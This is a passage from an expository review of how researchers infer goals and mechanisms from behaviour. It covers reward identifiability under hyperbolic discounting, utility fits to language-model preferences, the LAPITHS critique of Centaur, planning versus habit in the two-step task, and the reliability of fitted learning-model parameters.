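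Changing the environment can also separate an agent that likes some place on the left from one that turns left out of habit. It can't separate an agent that plans well for its goals from one that has the opposite goals and always picks the worst plan for them. The two behave identically in every maze, so the method would assign the second agent goals with the wrong sign. Amin and Singh avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming that the agent's planner is optimal.

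Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examined agents that are neither perfectly optimal nor consistent over time, again assuming that the observer knows their type. The standard agent chooses by softmax and discounts exponentially, so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Earlier research had shown that this agent's behaviour determines its reward up to "potential shaping", which shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. Softmax depends only on differences between values, so values of 3 and 1 give the same choice probabilities as 13 and 11. This ambiguity is mild because the best action in each state stays the same.

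Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), seems to fit human choices better. It makes preferences change as time passes. In Skalse and Abate's example, with k = 1, the rewards are −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step later. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

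Such an agent could deal with the conflict in different ways. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A naive one joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. An observer therefore needs to know more than the discount rate to interpret the agent's behaviour.

Even an observer who knows all of this can't fully recover the agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the agent's discounting and exponential discounting give the same relative weight to a reward one step away.

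For example, suppose an agent at a fork can stop, for a reward of 0, or go on. Under one reward function, going on gives a reward of 0 now and 2 at the next step, where the agent has no further choice. Under another, it gives 6 now and −10 at the next step.

| Discounting | Value of going on, first reward function | Value of going on, second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0 + 2/2 = 1 | 6 − 10/2 = 1 |
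| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3 |

The hyperbolic agent goes on equally often under both reward functions. Someone advising it to plan more patiently would need to know which one it has, because it should go on under one and stop under the other. They could not learn this from any amount of data from this fork, but they might from another environment. If an extra, unrewarded step delayed the later reward, the agent would value going on at 0.67 under the first reward function and 2.67 under the second, so its choices would differ.

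### Utility models fitted to language models

Researchers have also tried to infer goals from the preferences that language models express. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

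where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They found that such utilities described the choices of larger models more closely than those of smaller ones.

High accuracy on held-out comparisons is informative about behaviour because the model could easily fail to achieve it. A list of 100 outcomes contains 4,950 pairs, and the model has to predict all of them from 100 means and 100 variances. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities could predict more than two of the three choices. If the agent answered at random, the model would predict only half of new pairs correctly. An accuracy of 95% would show that the choices follow a nearly consistent ranking.

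Predictive accuracy doesn't show what produces the ranking. Suppose a language model always picks whichever outcome comes first in the prompt, and the researchers list every pair in alphabetical order. Utilities that decrease from A to Z will then predict every held-out choice. If the researchers instead present each pair in both orders, the fitted utilities will all be equal, and the language model will look indifferent between the outcomes even though it is still following the same rule.

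Better prompts can rule out this explanation, but others remain. The language model might rank outcomes by how much it would try to bring them about, or it might predict which answer a typical writer would give. Both processes would produce the same ranking and the same accuracy. Observers of people can usually dismiss bizarre explanations, such as that somebody always chooses what they least want. Predicting a typical writer's answer can't be dismissed as bizarre, because the model was trained on human writing.

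The size of the fitted utilities should also be read with caution. If a model picks x over y 84% of the time and the two variances add up to 1, the formula puts the means one unit apart. A logistic curve would put them about 1.7 units apart. If a prompt permits only two answers, a language model with no preference must still name one, and any slight leaning then counts as a difference in utility.

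The case that the language model has a real goal would be stronger if the same utilities also predicted its actions, such as which outcome it works towards when no one has asked it to compare outcomes. A fit to stated comparisons supports only a claim about how the model answers such questions.

### LAPITHS and the two-step task

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) warns against the "ascription fallacy", which is explaining an artificial system's output with a theory of human performance because the system performs like humans. Centaur's developers trained it to predict human choices, so we would expect a close match whatever mechanism it uses. LAPITHS is a framework for separating the question of whether a system performs like humans from the question of whether it uses the same process.

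Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that other systems could match Centaur's fit in the two-step task. They used five language models that had not been fine-tuned on Psych-101, Centaur's training data. Each model could look up information about the task in a file. For each of 300 human decisions, they collected 150 answers from a model and used the share that matched the human choice as the model's probability for that choice.

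| System | Mean NLL |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Five language models with the full file | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Cognitive model of the task | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current outcomes removed from the file | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.1, current outcomes removed from the file | 0.688 |
| Guessing | 0.693 |

The full file listed which options would pay out on the current trial, which the human players could not know. When the researchers removed this information, the two models they retested did little better than guessing. Centaur's score also isn't strictly comparable with those of the five language models, because it came directly from Centaur's probabilities, while the language models' scores came from repeated sampling.

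The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model can predict people as well as Centaur does, but it does illustrate the ascription fallacy, though perhaps not as intended. Systems that could look up the outcome scored almost as well as Centaur and better than the cognitive model. They used information that no participant had, so their good scores can't show that they made decisions as the participants did.

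Anderson had hoped that physiological data might settle questions like these, and Centaur's developers had reported that fine-tuning made the model's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans. Da Pelo and colleagues showed their language models an example, then asked them to produce activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision. The best model's patterns had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human scans, although the levels themselves were often very inaccurate. The models may have partly copied the example's general profile. The result doesn't refute the Centaur finding, which used a different measure, but it does show that a high correlation across brain regions can be weak evidence of a shared process.

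Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur's structure against four things they think human-like learning in this task requires. Centaur met one requirement, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. It failed the other three, which were updating from feedback, planning with an explicit model of the transitions, and having a limited memory. Structure counted for half of the overall plausibility score, which was 0.42 out of 1 even though Centaur scored 0.96 for matching human performance.

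This part of the argument is less convincing. Da Pelo and colleagues concluded that Centaur fails the feedback requirement because its weights stay fixed during the task. But Ji-An and colleagues' tiny networks also have fixed weights after training, and they can still update a value after every reward because they store it in the activity of their units. Da Pelo and colleagues also concluded that Centaur fails the planning requirement because it has no explicit component that combines transition probabilities with values. They inferred this from its general design and did not check whether its internal activity carries out an equivalent calculation. The lack of a labelled planning component therefore can't settle whether Centaur plans, any more than good predictions can.

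## Can fitting tell planning from learned habit?

Psychologists' traditional test for separating planning from habit is outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food pellet. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and later lets the animal press them again without giving it any food. An animal that plans knows which pellet each lever produces, so it avoids the lever for the flavour paired with illness. An animal acting from habit has only a stored value for each lever, which the illness did not change, so it treats the two levers alike.

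Devaluation tests produce few choices for a modeller to fit. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, which was meant to separate planning from model-free learning on every trial. Researchers have since used it with people, monkeys and rodents, and it has become the best-studied case of different mechanisms producing similar behaviour.

### The two-step task

The player first chooses A or B. A usually leads to state X and B to state Y, but a random 30% of trials have a "rare transition" to the other state. In each state the player chooses between two more options, whose payout probabilities drift between 25% and 75%.

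Suppose a player chooses A, lands in Y through a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits the win to A and becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner learns that Y is good and knows that B is the usual way to get there, so it becomes more likely to switch to B.

The planner calculates the value V of each state and then works out what each action is worth:

value of A = 0.7 × V(X) + 0.3 × V(Y)

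value of B = 0.3 × V(X) + 0.7 × V(Y)

To keep the arithmetic short, give each state a single payout instead of two options, start every value at 0.5, and use a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 5. The win in Y raises V(Y) to 0.75, which makes A worth 0.575 and B worth 0.675. The planner then repeats A only 38% of the time. The model-free learner raises the value of A itself to 0.75, leaves B at 0.5, and repeats A 78% of the time. The same calculation for all four kinds of trial gives these chances of repeating the first choice, known as stay probabilities:

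| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 78% | 62% |
| Rare transition, reward | 78% | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 22% | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 22% | 62% |

The model-free learner's decision to stay or switch depends only on the reward, whereas a reward encourages the planner to stay after a common transition and switch after a rare one. Many researchers have treated this statistical interaction between reward and transition as the signature of planning.

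### A model-free learner with the planner's signature

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to find out when this signature can be trusted. They began with the practical problem that planning brings hardly any extra reward in the original task. With the best possible settings, their planner won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free learner on 55.8%, while random choice would win on 50%. People who have heard the rules will plan anyway, but animals often abandon a demanding strategy that brings no extra reward.

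They therefore studied a reduced task in which planning does help. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each state has a single reward probability. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two swap every 50 trials. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

But the model-free learner now showed the planner's interaction too. The interaction came from the values the learner had before the trial began, not from its update, which does not depend on the transition.

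An action is correct here if it usually leads to the richer state. The correct action wins 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the other wins 32%, so a learner that wins 59% of trials chooses correctly about three-quarters of the time. The table shows how likely each combination of events is after a correct choice and after an incorrect one, and how often the choice was correct when that combination occurred.

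| Events on the trial | Chance after a correct choice | Chance after a wrong choice | Share of these trials with a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 64% | 16% | 92% |
| Rare transition, reward | 4% | 16% | 43% |
| Common transition, no reward | 16% | 64% | 43% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 16% | 4% | 92% |

When the learner chooses correctly, it usually already values that action well above the other. When it chooses wrongly, the two values tend to be close together, or it has picked the lower-valued action by chance. So a reward after a rare transition tends to come when the chosen action had only a small lead, or none. After the learner's usual update, that action still has a smaller lead than it would after a common transition, so the learner switches more often. The interaction reflects what the learner valued before the trial, not how it learned from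 the trial.

Akam and colleagues found the same false signature when the payout chances drifted and when they stayed fixed at 80% and 20%. It disappeared when both states paid out half the time, because no action was then better than another. In the original task, they thought the effect was too weak to cast doubt on the existing human studies.

The remedy, which an earlier study had proposed, is to add a predictor to the regression that researchers use to analyse stay probabilities:

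log-odds of staying = c₀ + c₁ × reward + c₂ × transition + c₃ × interaction + c₄ × correct

Each predictor is +0.5 or −0.5, and the last one records whether the previous choice was correct. It accounts for the tendency to repeat good choices, which had been inflating c₃. Including it reduced c₃ to about zero for the model-free learner and by a third for the planner, where it stayed clearly positive.

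When the payout chances drifted, the researchers had to scale the predictor by the current difference between the two states' payout chances, because a simple record of right or wrong was not enough. The correction also needs more data, because the correct and interaction predictors are correlated and their effects are hard to separate in a small sample.

### Strategies that imitate planning

Even the corrected analysis can mistake other strategies for planning. The simplest one that Akam and colleagues describe is "reward-as-cue", which uses the last outcome as a signal for what to do next:

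- after a win in X or a miss in Y, choose A;
- after a win in Y or a miss in X, choose B.

A player who chooses A, lands in Y and wins will therefore switch to B, just as a planner would. But this player is using one of four learned responses, one for each situation, and doesn't consider where B leads. Model-free learning is enough to acquire these responses, and they never need to change when the payouts swap, because a win in X is always a sign that X is the richer state.

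An animal would have some reason to learn this rule. Except just after a swap, the last outcome correctly indicates the richer state 80% of the time, so following the rule earns a reward on about 60% of trials, slightly more often than ordinary model-free learning does.

Researchers can detect reward-as-cue by checking whether choices depend on trials before the last one. Events from several trials ago still affect a planner's values, though their influence gradually fades, whereas a reward-as-cue player responds only to the last trial.

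The latent-state strategy passes this test as well. It assumes that either X or Y is the richer state and keeps a probability p that it is X. After a win in Y, Bayes' rule gives

p ← 0.2p / [0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)]

and the player then allows for a small chance ω that the payouts have swapped:

p ← (1 − ω)p + ω(1 − p)

Starting from p = 0.5, a win in Y lowers p to 0.2, or slightly more once the player allows for a swap. The player now thinks Y is richer and chooses B with a fixed high probability (81% in most simulations). The belief depends on many past trials, so their influence fades gradually, as it does for a planner. With the best settings, the latent-state player also won about as often as the planner.

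Whether this counts as a habit depends partly on the definition. The player never works out what A or B would lead to, and its response to each belief is fixed, but the belief itself is a simple model of the world. Akam and colleagues suggest that model-free and model-based learning are better seen as two ends of a spectrum, but they still think it matters whether an agent predicts the consequences of its actions.

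### When likelihood comparison works

The researchers then asked whether fitting could succeed where stay probabilities had failed. They simulated five agents: the planner, the reward-as-cue and latent-state players, and two model-free learners that differed in how they passed credit back to the first choice. Each agent played 100,000 trials of the original task and 100,000 of the reduced one. They fitted all five models to each set of choices, and the model that had generated the data had the highest likelihood in all ten cases.

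Likelihood works better here because it uses the details of each trial's history, while stay probabilities average over them. Suppose a planner in the reduced task values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.5, with the same learning rate and inverse temperature as before. It chooses A 77% of the time. A win in X can only raise V(X) to 0.95, which raises the chance of choosing A to 79%. A miss in Y lowers V(Y) to 0.25, which raises the chance to 88%. For a latent-state player, the two events are equally good evidence, since each multiplies by four the odds that X is richer. Such differences are small on any one trial, but they add up over a long record.

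This success depended on the true strategy being one of the candidates. In the same simulations, the planner had a higher likelihood on the latent-state player's data than either model-free learner did. A researcher who compared only planning with model-free learning would therefore have wrongly concluded that this player was planning, and more data would have made that conclusion look more certain. Model recovery would not have exposed the mistake, because it simulates only the listed candidates.

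Researchers can also mistake planning for habit. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that keeps re-estimating where each action leads. If it relies heavily on the latest transition, then after choosing A, landing in Y and winning, it expects A to lead to Y again and has little reason to switch. In the regression, this planner responded more to reward and to transition than to their interaction, so a researcher looking for the usual signature could underestimate how much it was planning. Other researchers have proposed that people who seem model-free in this task may be planning over whole sequences of actions.

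The comparison is also much harder with experimental data than with simulations. People usually complete only about 200 trials, they may mix several strategies, and a real strategy is unlikely to match any of the equations exactly. For animals, the usual list of models seems incomplete, since none of the classical models shows the indifference after a rewarded rare transition that tiny networks revealed in several rats and mice.

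These problems are less serious for people with little training, because experimenters explain the transitions to them beforehand and 200 trials gives them little time to discover a rule like reward-as-cue. The problems are more serious after long training. Early on, a demanding second task disrupts people's planning, but after much more practice their choices still look planned while they do both tasks. Akam and colleagues suggest that these people may have replaced planning with a latent-state strategy. The same doubt applies to laboratory animals, which usually train for a long time before recording starts.

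### Changing the task and recording from the brain

Changing where the actions lead is one way to separate the strategies. If A starts leading mostly to Y, a win in X becomes a reason to choose B, so the reward-as-cue player's fixed responses stop working. A planner only has to relearn the transitions. A player relying purely on latent states would have to track a more complicated condition, choosing A when X is richer and A leads to X, or when Y is richer and A leads to Y.

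Researchers built this change into the transition-reversal task partly to prevent habits that look like planning, as Ji-An and colleagues note. The change makes simple imitations of planning much less useful, but it can't rule out every strategy that nobody has thought of.

Researchers can also look for evidence in the brain. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from 661 neurons in two macaques playing a version of the two-step task. Activity in all four recorded brain regions depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, most strongly in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. In the caudate, a deeper region involved in learning from reward, the neural estimates of the options' values flipped after a rare transition.

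These recordings add evidence that choices alone can't provide, because the latent-state player updates its belief from the state it reached and the outcome, without needing to register whether the transition was rare. But a brain might register a surprising event without using it to plan. The researchers also derived the values they looked for from planning and model-free equations fitted to the monkeys' choices, so this part of the evidence depends partly on those equations being a good description.

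### A network trained without a planning algorithm

Artificial agents offer a cleaner test, because researchers know how the agents were trained and can inspect them afterwards. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units on a two-step task similar to the reduced one. The richer state gave a reward 90% of the time and the poorer state 10%. At each step the network received the current state, its last action and the last reward.

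A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights over 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. The network still used the activity of its units to adapt when the payouts swapped. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow training across many related episodes or tasks produces a network that can learn quickly by itself. On a bandit task, the network's own learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to adjust its weights.

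In the two-step task, the network's stay probabilities showed the interaction expected of a planner. The influence of earlier trials faded gradually, which rules out reward-as-cue. A planner's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's, and the part of a model-free learner's errors that differed from the planner's accounted for almost none. Wang and Kurth-Nelson concluded that model-free training had produced model-based behaviour, and suggested that something similar might happen in the prefrontal cortex.

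This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the planner in the comparison used a latent state itself. It kept a probability p that X was the richer state and calculated the expected payout in X as

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

The close match is therefore good evidence that the network had learned to infer which state was richer, but much weaker evidence that it used the transitions to look ahead. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so training could have built the link between "X is richer" and "choose A" into the weights, and the network would not have needed to plan.

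### Reading an agent's choice probabilities

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks of this kind and examined their activity and choice probabilities. The activity fell into four groups, according to which state the network had reached and whether it had received a reward. The reward-as-cue player distinguishes the same four situations. But within each group the networks' activity formed a curve, and the position along the curve roughly matched how likely the network was to choose each action. A pure reward-as-cue player would have only one set of choice probabilities per group.

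They then fitted four families of models to the networks: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best. But when Ji-An and Mattar compared the predicted choice probabilities with the networks' own on each trial, only the latent-state predictions agreed with the networks. Further training brought the networks closer to the latent-state solution.

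Researchers can make this comparison because an artificial agent outputs a probability for each action. With a person or a rat, they see only the chosen action. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of choosing A, and one model predicts 80% while another predicts 72%. With recorded choices alone, the expected difference in log-likelihood would reach twice its standard error only after more than 400 such trials. If researchers can read the 80% directly, one trial is enough to show that the second model is wrong.

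Ji-An and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 using their phase portraits, which plot how each event changes an agent's preference. They trained five networks, again with 48 units, on a task with 80:20 transitions and payouts. The networks won on 64% of trials, close to the 68% that a player who always knew the correct action would win.

The portraits can separate a planner from a latent-state player because the two respond differently to surprises. The simplest planner in their comparison keeps a single value for X and assumes that Y is worth the exact opposite. With a learning rate of 0.5, a win in Y has these effects:

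| Player | Starting undecided | Starting strongly in favour of X |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's value for X | 0 → −0.50 | 0.90 → −0.05 |
| Latent-state player's probability that X is richer | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.95 → 0.83 |

The planner changes more when it had strongly favoured X, because the win produces a larger prediction error, whereas the latent-state player changes less, because it treats one surprising win as weak evidence against a confident belief. Repeated misses also distinguish the two, as they distinguish a model-free learner from a latent-state one.

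The trained networks behaved like a Bayesian learner with one belief (the latent-state strategy), not like the one-value planner or a planner with separate values for X and Y. This agrees with the 2022 result, but the two studies are not fully independent because they share two researchers and used similar networks. Both suggest that the earlier description of such networks as model-based was wrong, or at least overstated.

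The latent-state model did not match the networks exactly either. A Bayesian learner with a given preference always changes it in the same way after a given event, but the networks' changes varied slightly with the sequence of events that had led to that preference. Ji-An and colleagues call this a history effect and conclude that the way the networks store past inputs distorts their inference. Earlier in training, the networks had differed substantially from every known cognitive model.

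The networks also changed their preferences differently from the rats and mice that did the same task, which weakens the inference from trained networks to brains. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had pointed out that their network and rats show the same pattern of stay probabilities, but the phase portraits show that agents can share that pattern while learning from each trial in different ways.

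## What fitted parameters measure

Many researchers fit cognitive models more to estimate the parameters than to find out which model fits best. A psychiatrist may want to know whether people with depression have a lower learning rate, and a developmental psychologist may want to know whether choices become less noisy with age. Both treat the fitted value as a measurement of the person, but it also depends on the task, the fitting method and whatever the model leaves out.

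### The trade-off between learning rate and inverse temperature

In Q-learning, a choice between two options depends on the difference between their values multiplied by the inverse temperature β, and the size of that difference depends partly on the learning rate α. Suppose both values start at 0 and a player wins a reward of 1 on A. A is then worth α, so the log-odds of choosing A again are α × β. A slow learner who follows values strictly can therefore behave like a faster learner who follows them loosely.

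| What has happened on A so far | P(A) with α = 0.05, β = 20 | P(A) with α = 0.1, β = 10 | P(A) with α = 0.2, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Win, win | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Win, miss | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Win, win, miss | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of four, but the predictions differ by at most six percentage points. Even in the last row, it would take roughly 250 to 300 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right setting over the one furthest from it.

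Longer records help separate α from β if the values have time to settle. When A is rewarded on 80% of plays, its value approaches 0.8 whatever α is, so β can be estimated from choices made after the values settle, and α from how quickly they settle. In a short task, or one whose reward probabilities reverse often, the values rarely settle for long. A researcher comparing two groups on such a task could report a difference in learning rate (α) when the groups differ instead in how strictly they follow values (β).

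Extra measurements can make the two parameters easier to estimate separately. Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, fitted response times together with choices. A fast response suggests that the agent values one option much more than the other, which the choice alone doesn't show.

### Two fitting methods, two sets of parameters

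In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues tested how much the fitting method matters. They used two methods to fit the same reinforcement learning models to ten data sets of people and animals playing various bandit tasks. The first was Nelder-Mead, the usual search algorithm, which tries a small cluster of parameter settings and keeps replacing the worst one. The second was a neural network trained to estimate the parameters.

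The two methods predicted choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameters. The likelihood seems to have had long, nearly flat regions, where two programs could stop at distant points with almost the same fit. A search stuck in a local optimum would normally have ended with a worse fit.

Since the score couldn't say which estimates to believe, Xiong and colleagues compared them in four other ways:

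- **Generalisability:** how much worse the model predicted new choices than the ones used to fit it.
- **Robustness:** how well the predictions held up after a small change to the parameters.
- **Identifiability:** how closely the method recovered known parameters from limited simulated data.
- **Test-retest reliability:** how similar the estimates were when the same subject was measured again.

The neural network did better on all four tests. Only the identifiability test compares the estimates with the true values, and it uses simulated players who follow the model exactly. A method could therefore give stable estimates that generalise well but are still wrong about a real player.

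Smaller fitting decisions can also change the result. Learning rates have to lie between 0 and 1, and a program can enforce this with a hard boundary or with a smooth transformation that never quite reaches 0 or 1. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Nunes and Rudiuk, 2018) compared the two methods in simulations of a common learning task and advised against hard boundaries.

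### Testing the same people twice

If a learning rate is a lasting trait, people who have a high learning rate today should also have one next month. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) checked this by testing people online twice, five weeks apart. One group of 69 people made 160 choices in a bandit task, and another group of 47 made 250 in a reversal task.

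They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and they called anything below 0.5 poor. The table shows results for a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses. They fitted the model with a hierarchical method, which uses the whole group's results to moderate extreme individual estimates.

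| Measure | Bandit task | Reversal task | Simulated players with fixed parameters, bandit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for gains | 0.22 | about 0 | 0.62 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Inverse temperature | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Staying after a win | 0.53 | 0.62 | n/a |
| Shifting after a loss | 0.48 | 0.54 | n/a |

Maximum likelihood gave even lower values in the bandit task, between 0.08 and 0.16. Personality questionnaires given to the same participants had values between 0.67 and 0.93, so the participants were not simply careless. Counts of how often people stayed or shifted were also more stable than most of the fitted parameters.

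The simulated players show that the method could have detected stable parameters in the bandit task, at least for losses and inverse temperature. Schaaf and colleagues concluded that much of the instability came from the participants themselves, and found that changes in stress and happiness explained part of it. However, real people may not follow the model exactly, as the simulated players did. If the model leaves out something that people do, its fitted parameters will partly reflect that, so they could change between sessions even if a person's learning rate didn't.

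Schaaf and colleagues summarise other studies that found different reliabilities. In a reversal task, the reliability of learning rates ranged from 0.16 to 0.59 depending on the fitting method. In a sequential learning task, it ranged from −0.20 to 0.95 depending on how the researchers cleaned and fitted the data, and averaged between 0.40 and 0.45. Reliability was highest, at 0.74 to 0.82, in a task in which people stated their predictions. If someone predicts 40, sees 60 and then predicts 50, they have corrected half of their error, so their learning rate is 0.5. The researcher can calculate the learning rate from the predictions instead of inferring it from choices between two options, so it can't trade off against an inverse temperature.

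Fitted parameters are sometimes more stable than raw behaviour. In two data sets from another trial-and-error learning task, two parameters were much more reliable than two simple behavioural summaries, and the parameters tended to become more reliable with more time on the task.

Low reliability also weakens any link between a parameter and a symptom, as Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, point out. The standard formula is:

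observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the parameter × reliability of the symptom score)

If learning rates have a reliability of 0.22 and symptoms are measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would appear as about 0.23. A study would need about 140 people, instead of about 30, for an 80% chance of detecting it. This may be one reason comparisons of learning rates between patients and healthy people have given mixed results. However, this calculation treats all of the instability in learning rates as error. If they really change with mood, a single session could still provide useful information about how a person is learning that day.

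### The same parameter in different tasks

Researchers also compare parameters between experiments, as if a learning rate of 0.3 meant the same thing in each. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, separate two assumptions behind this practice: that a person's parameters carry over from task to task (generalisability), and that each parameter isolates one mental process (interpretability).

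The literature fits neither assumption well. Average learning rates for similar groups of adults have ranged from 0.05 to 0.7. Across studies of children and teenagers in the same age range, the learning rate has increased with age, decreased, followed a U-shape or stayed the same.

Those studies used different participants as well as different tasks, so Eckstein and colleagues had the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, do three learning tasks. People's learning rates in one task did not predict their rates in the others, and the rates changed with age differently across tasks. Decision noise was more consistent across tasks, but it did not appear to measure a single process either. Reviewers of the full report, *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, objected that it gave too little weight to the parameters that were consistent across tasks, which they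 said included the learning rate for positive outcomes.

The differences arise partly because people sensibly adapt to the task. If the right answer always pays, a single miss rules an option out, so the best learning rate is 1. If the better of two machines pays 80% of the time, a player should tolerate an occasional miss, so the best rate is much lower. A person who does well at both tasks will have two very different learning rates.

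In the three tasks, each parameter was consistently related to what people did, such as how often they repeated an unrewarded choice. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that parameters describe behaviour more reliably than they describe the process behind it. They recommend checking separately for each task what a parameter measures, using simulations and other measures of the same people.

### Working memory that looks like reinforcement learning

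A model can also fit well but lead researchers to attribute behaviour to the wrong process. In one study that Eckstein and colleagues discuss, 187 young people learned by trial and error which response went with each of several pictures. The researchers fitted an ordinary reinforcement learning model separately to blocks with three pictures and blocks with five. Learning rates didn't change with age in the three-picture blocks but increased with age in the five-picture blocks.

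The explanation was working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind for a short time. With three pictures, people can mostly just remember which response was right. With five, they have to rely more on slower learning. A combined model adds the two contributions:

P(action) = (1 − η) × P(reinforcement learning) + η × P(working memory)

where η is the weight on working memory. When the researchers fitted this model to all the blocks together, η was larger for small sets of pictures. The slower learning improved with age, and working memory capacity did not. The simpler model had been measuring mostly memory in one kind of block and more of the slow learning in the other, and had called both a learning rate.

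Anne Collins has since questioned whether the slow process is reinforcement learning. She re-analysed seven data sets in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), which describes her talk on the paper, her account combines working memory, which tracks whether an action succeeded, with a slower habit process that ignores outcomes. The habit process strengthens the link between a situation and whatever action the person takes there.

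A process that does not use reward can look like learning from reward. Suppose one of three keys is correct for a picture, and working memory helps a player press it on 80% of trials. If each press strengthens the habit for that key and weakens the habits for the others, their strengths settle at about 0.8 for the correct key and 0.1 for each wrong one. A Q-learning model would fit this preference by giving the correct key a high value, although the habit process never used the reward.

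The Q-learning and habit accounts differ on what happens after a mistake. In Q-learning, an unrewarded press leaves the wrong key's value at 0 or lowers it. In the habit account, with a habit rate of 0.1, the same press raises that key's strength from 0.1 to 0.19. If the habit account is right, people should tend to repeat a mistake once they no longer hold its outcome in working memory.

Collins also chose her model by comparing it with others, so a better explanation may be missing from her list too. She argues only that learning from reward is not always reinforcement learning. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) reached part of the same conclusion with a different method. Their hybrid networks predicted people well only with a flexible memory of past rewards, which also casts doubt on models that only adjust a single value up or down. This result doesn't show that the slow process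 ignores outcomes.

### What ends up in the noise parameter

The inverse temperature is supposed to measure how random an agent's choices are. In practice, it measures how random they look to the model.

Suppose one machine is always worth 0.5 more than the other, and a player chooses it three times, then the other machine once, in a repeating cycle. The player chooses the better machine 75% of the time, so a softmax model fits best with a β of about 2.2. Its mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.56, not much better than the 0.69 for guessing. A model that included the four-choice cycle would predict every choice. The player's choices aren't random, and β is low entirely because the softmax model leaves out the cycle.

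Accidental key presses have a similar effect. If a player picks the higher-valued machine on 99 choices out of 100, with the same lead of 0.5, the best-fitting β is 9.2. Four more slips lower it to 5.9, although the player values the machines as before. Guo (2025) notes that such outliers can bias parameters fitted by log-likelihood, and tests three alternative scores that are less sensitive to them.

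Hand-written models often miss structure in the data. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes DataDIVER, which searches automatically for programs that predict choices. Its best-fitting programs beat a strong hand-written model on all five data sets, which came from people, rats, monkeys and flies. The typical probability they gave to each choice was higher by an average of 4.1 percentage points.

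If a flexible neural network predicts new choices better than a cognitive model does, the choices contain structure that the cognitive model treats as noise. When the two predict equally well, the remaining errors may come from real randomness or from a pattern that the network also missed. The network's score is therefore a lower bound on how predictable the agent is.

### Are people with lower IQs noisier or just different?

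Ger and colleagues, in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice-behavior*, applied this idea to individuals. They simulated 300 players of the two-step task. A third mixed planning with model-free learning, a third repeated past choices out of habit, and a third chose largely at random with a bias towards one hand. They then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of these three models. By checking whether a recurrent network outperformed that model, the laboratory could tell about 86% of the time whether the model was right for a given player.

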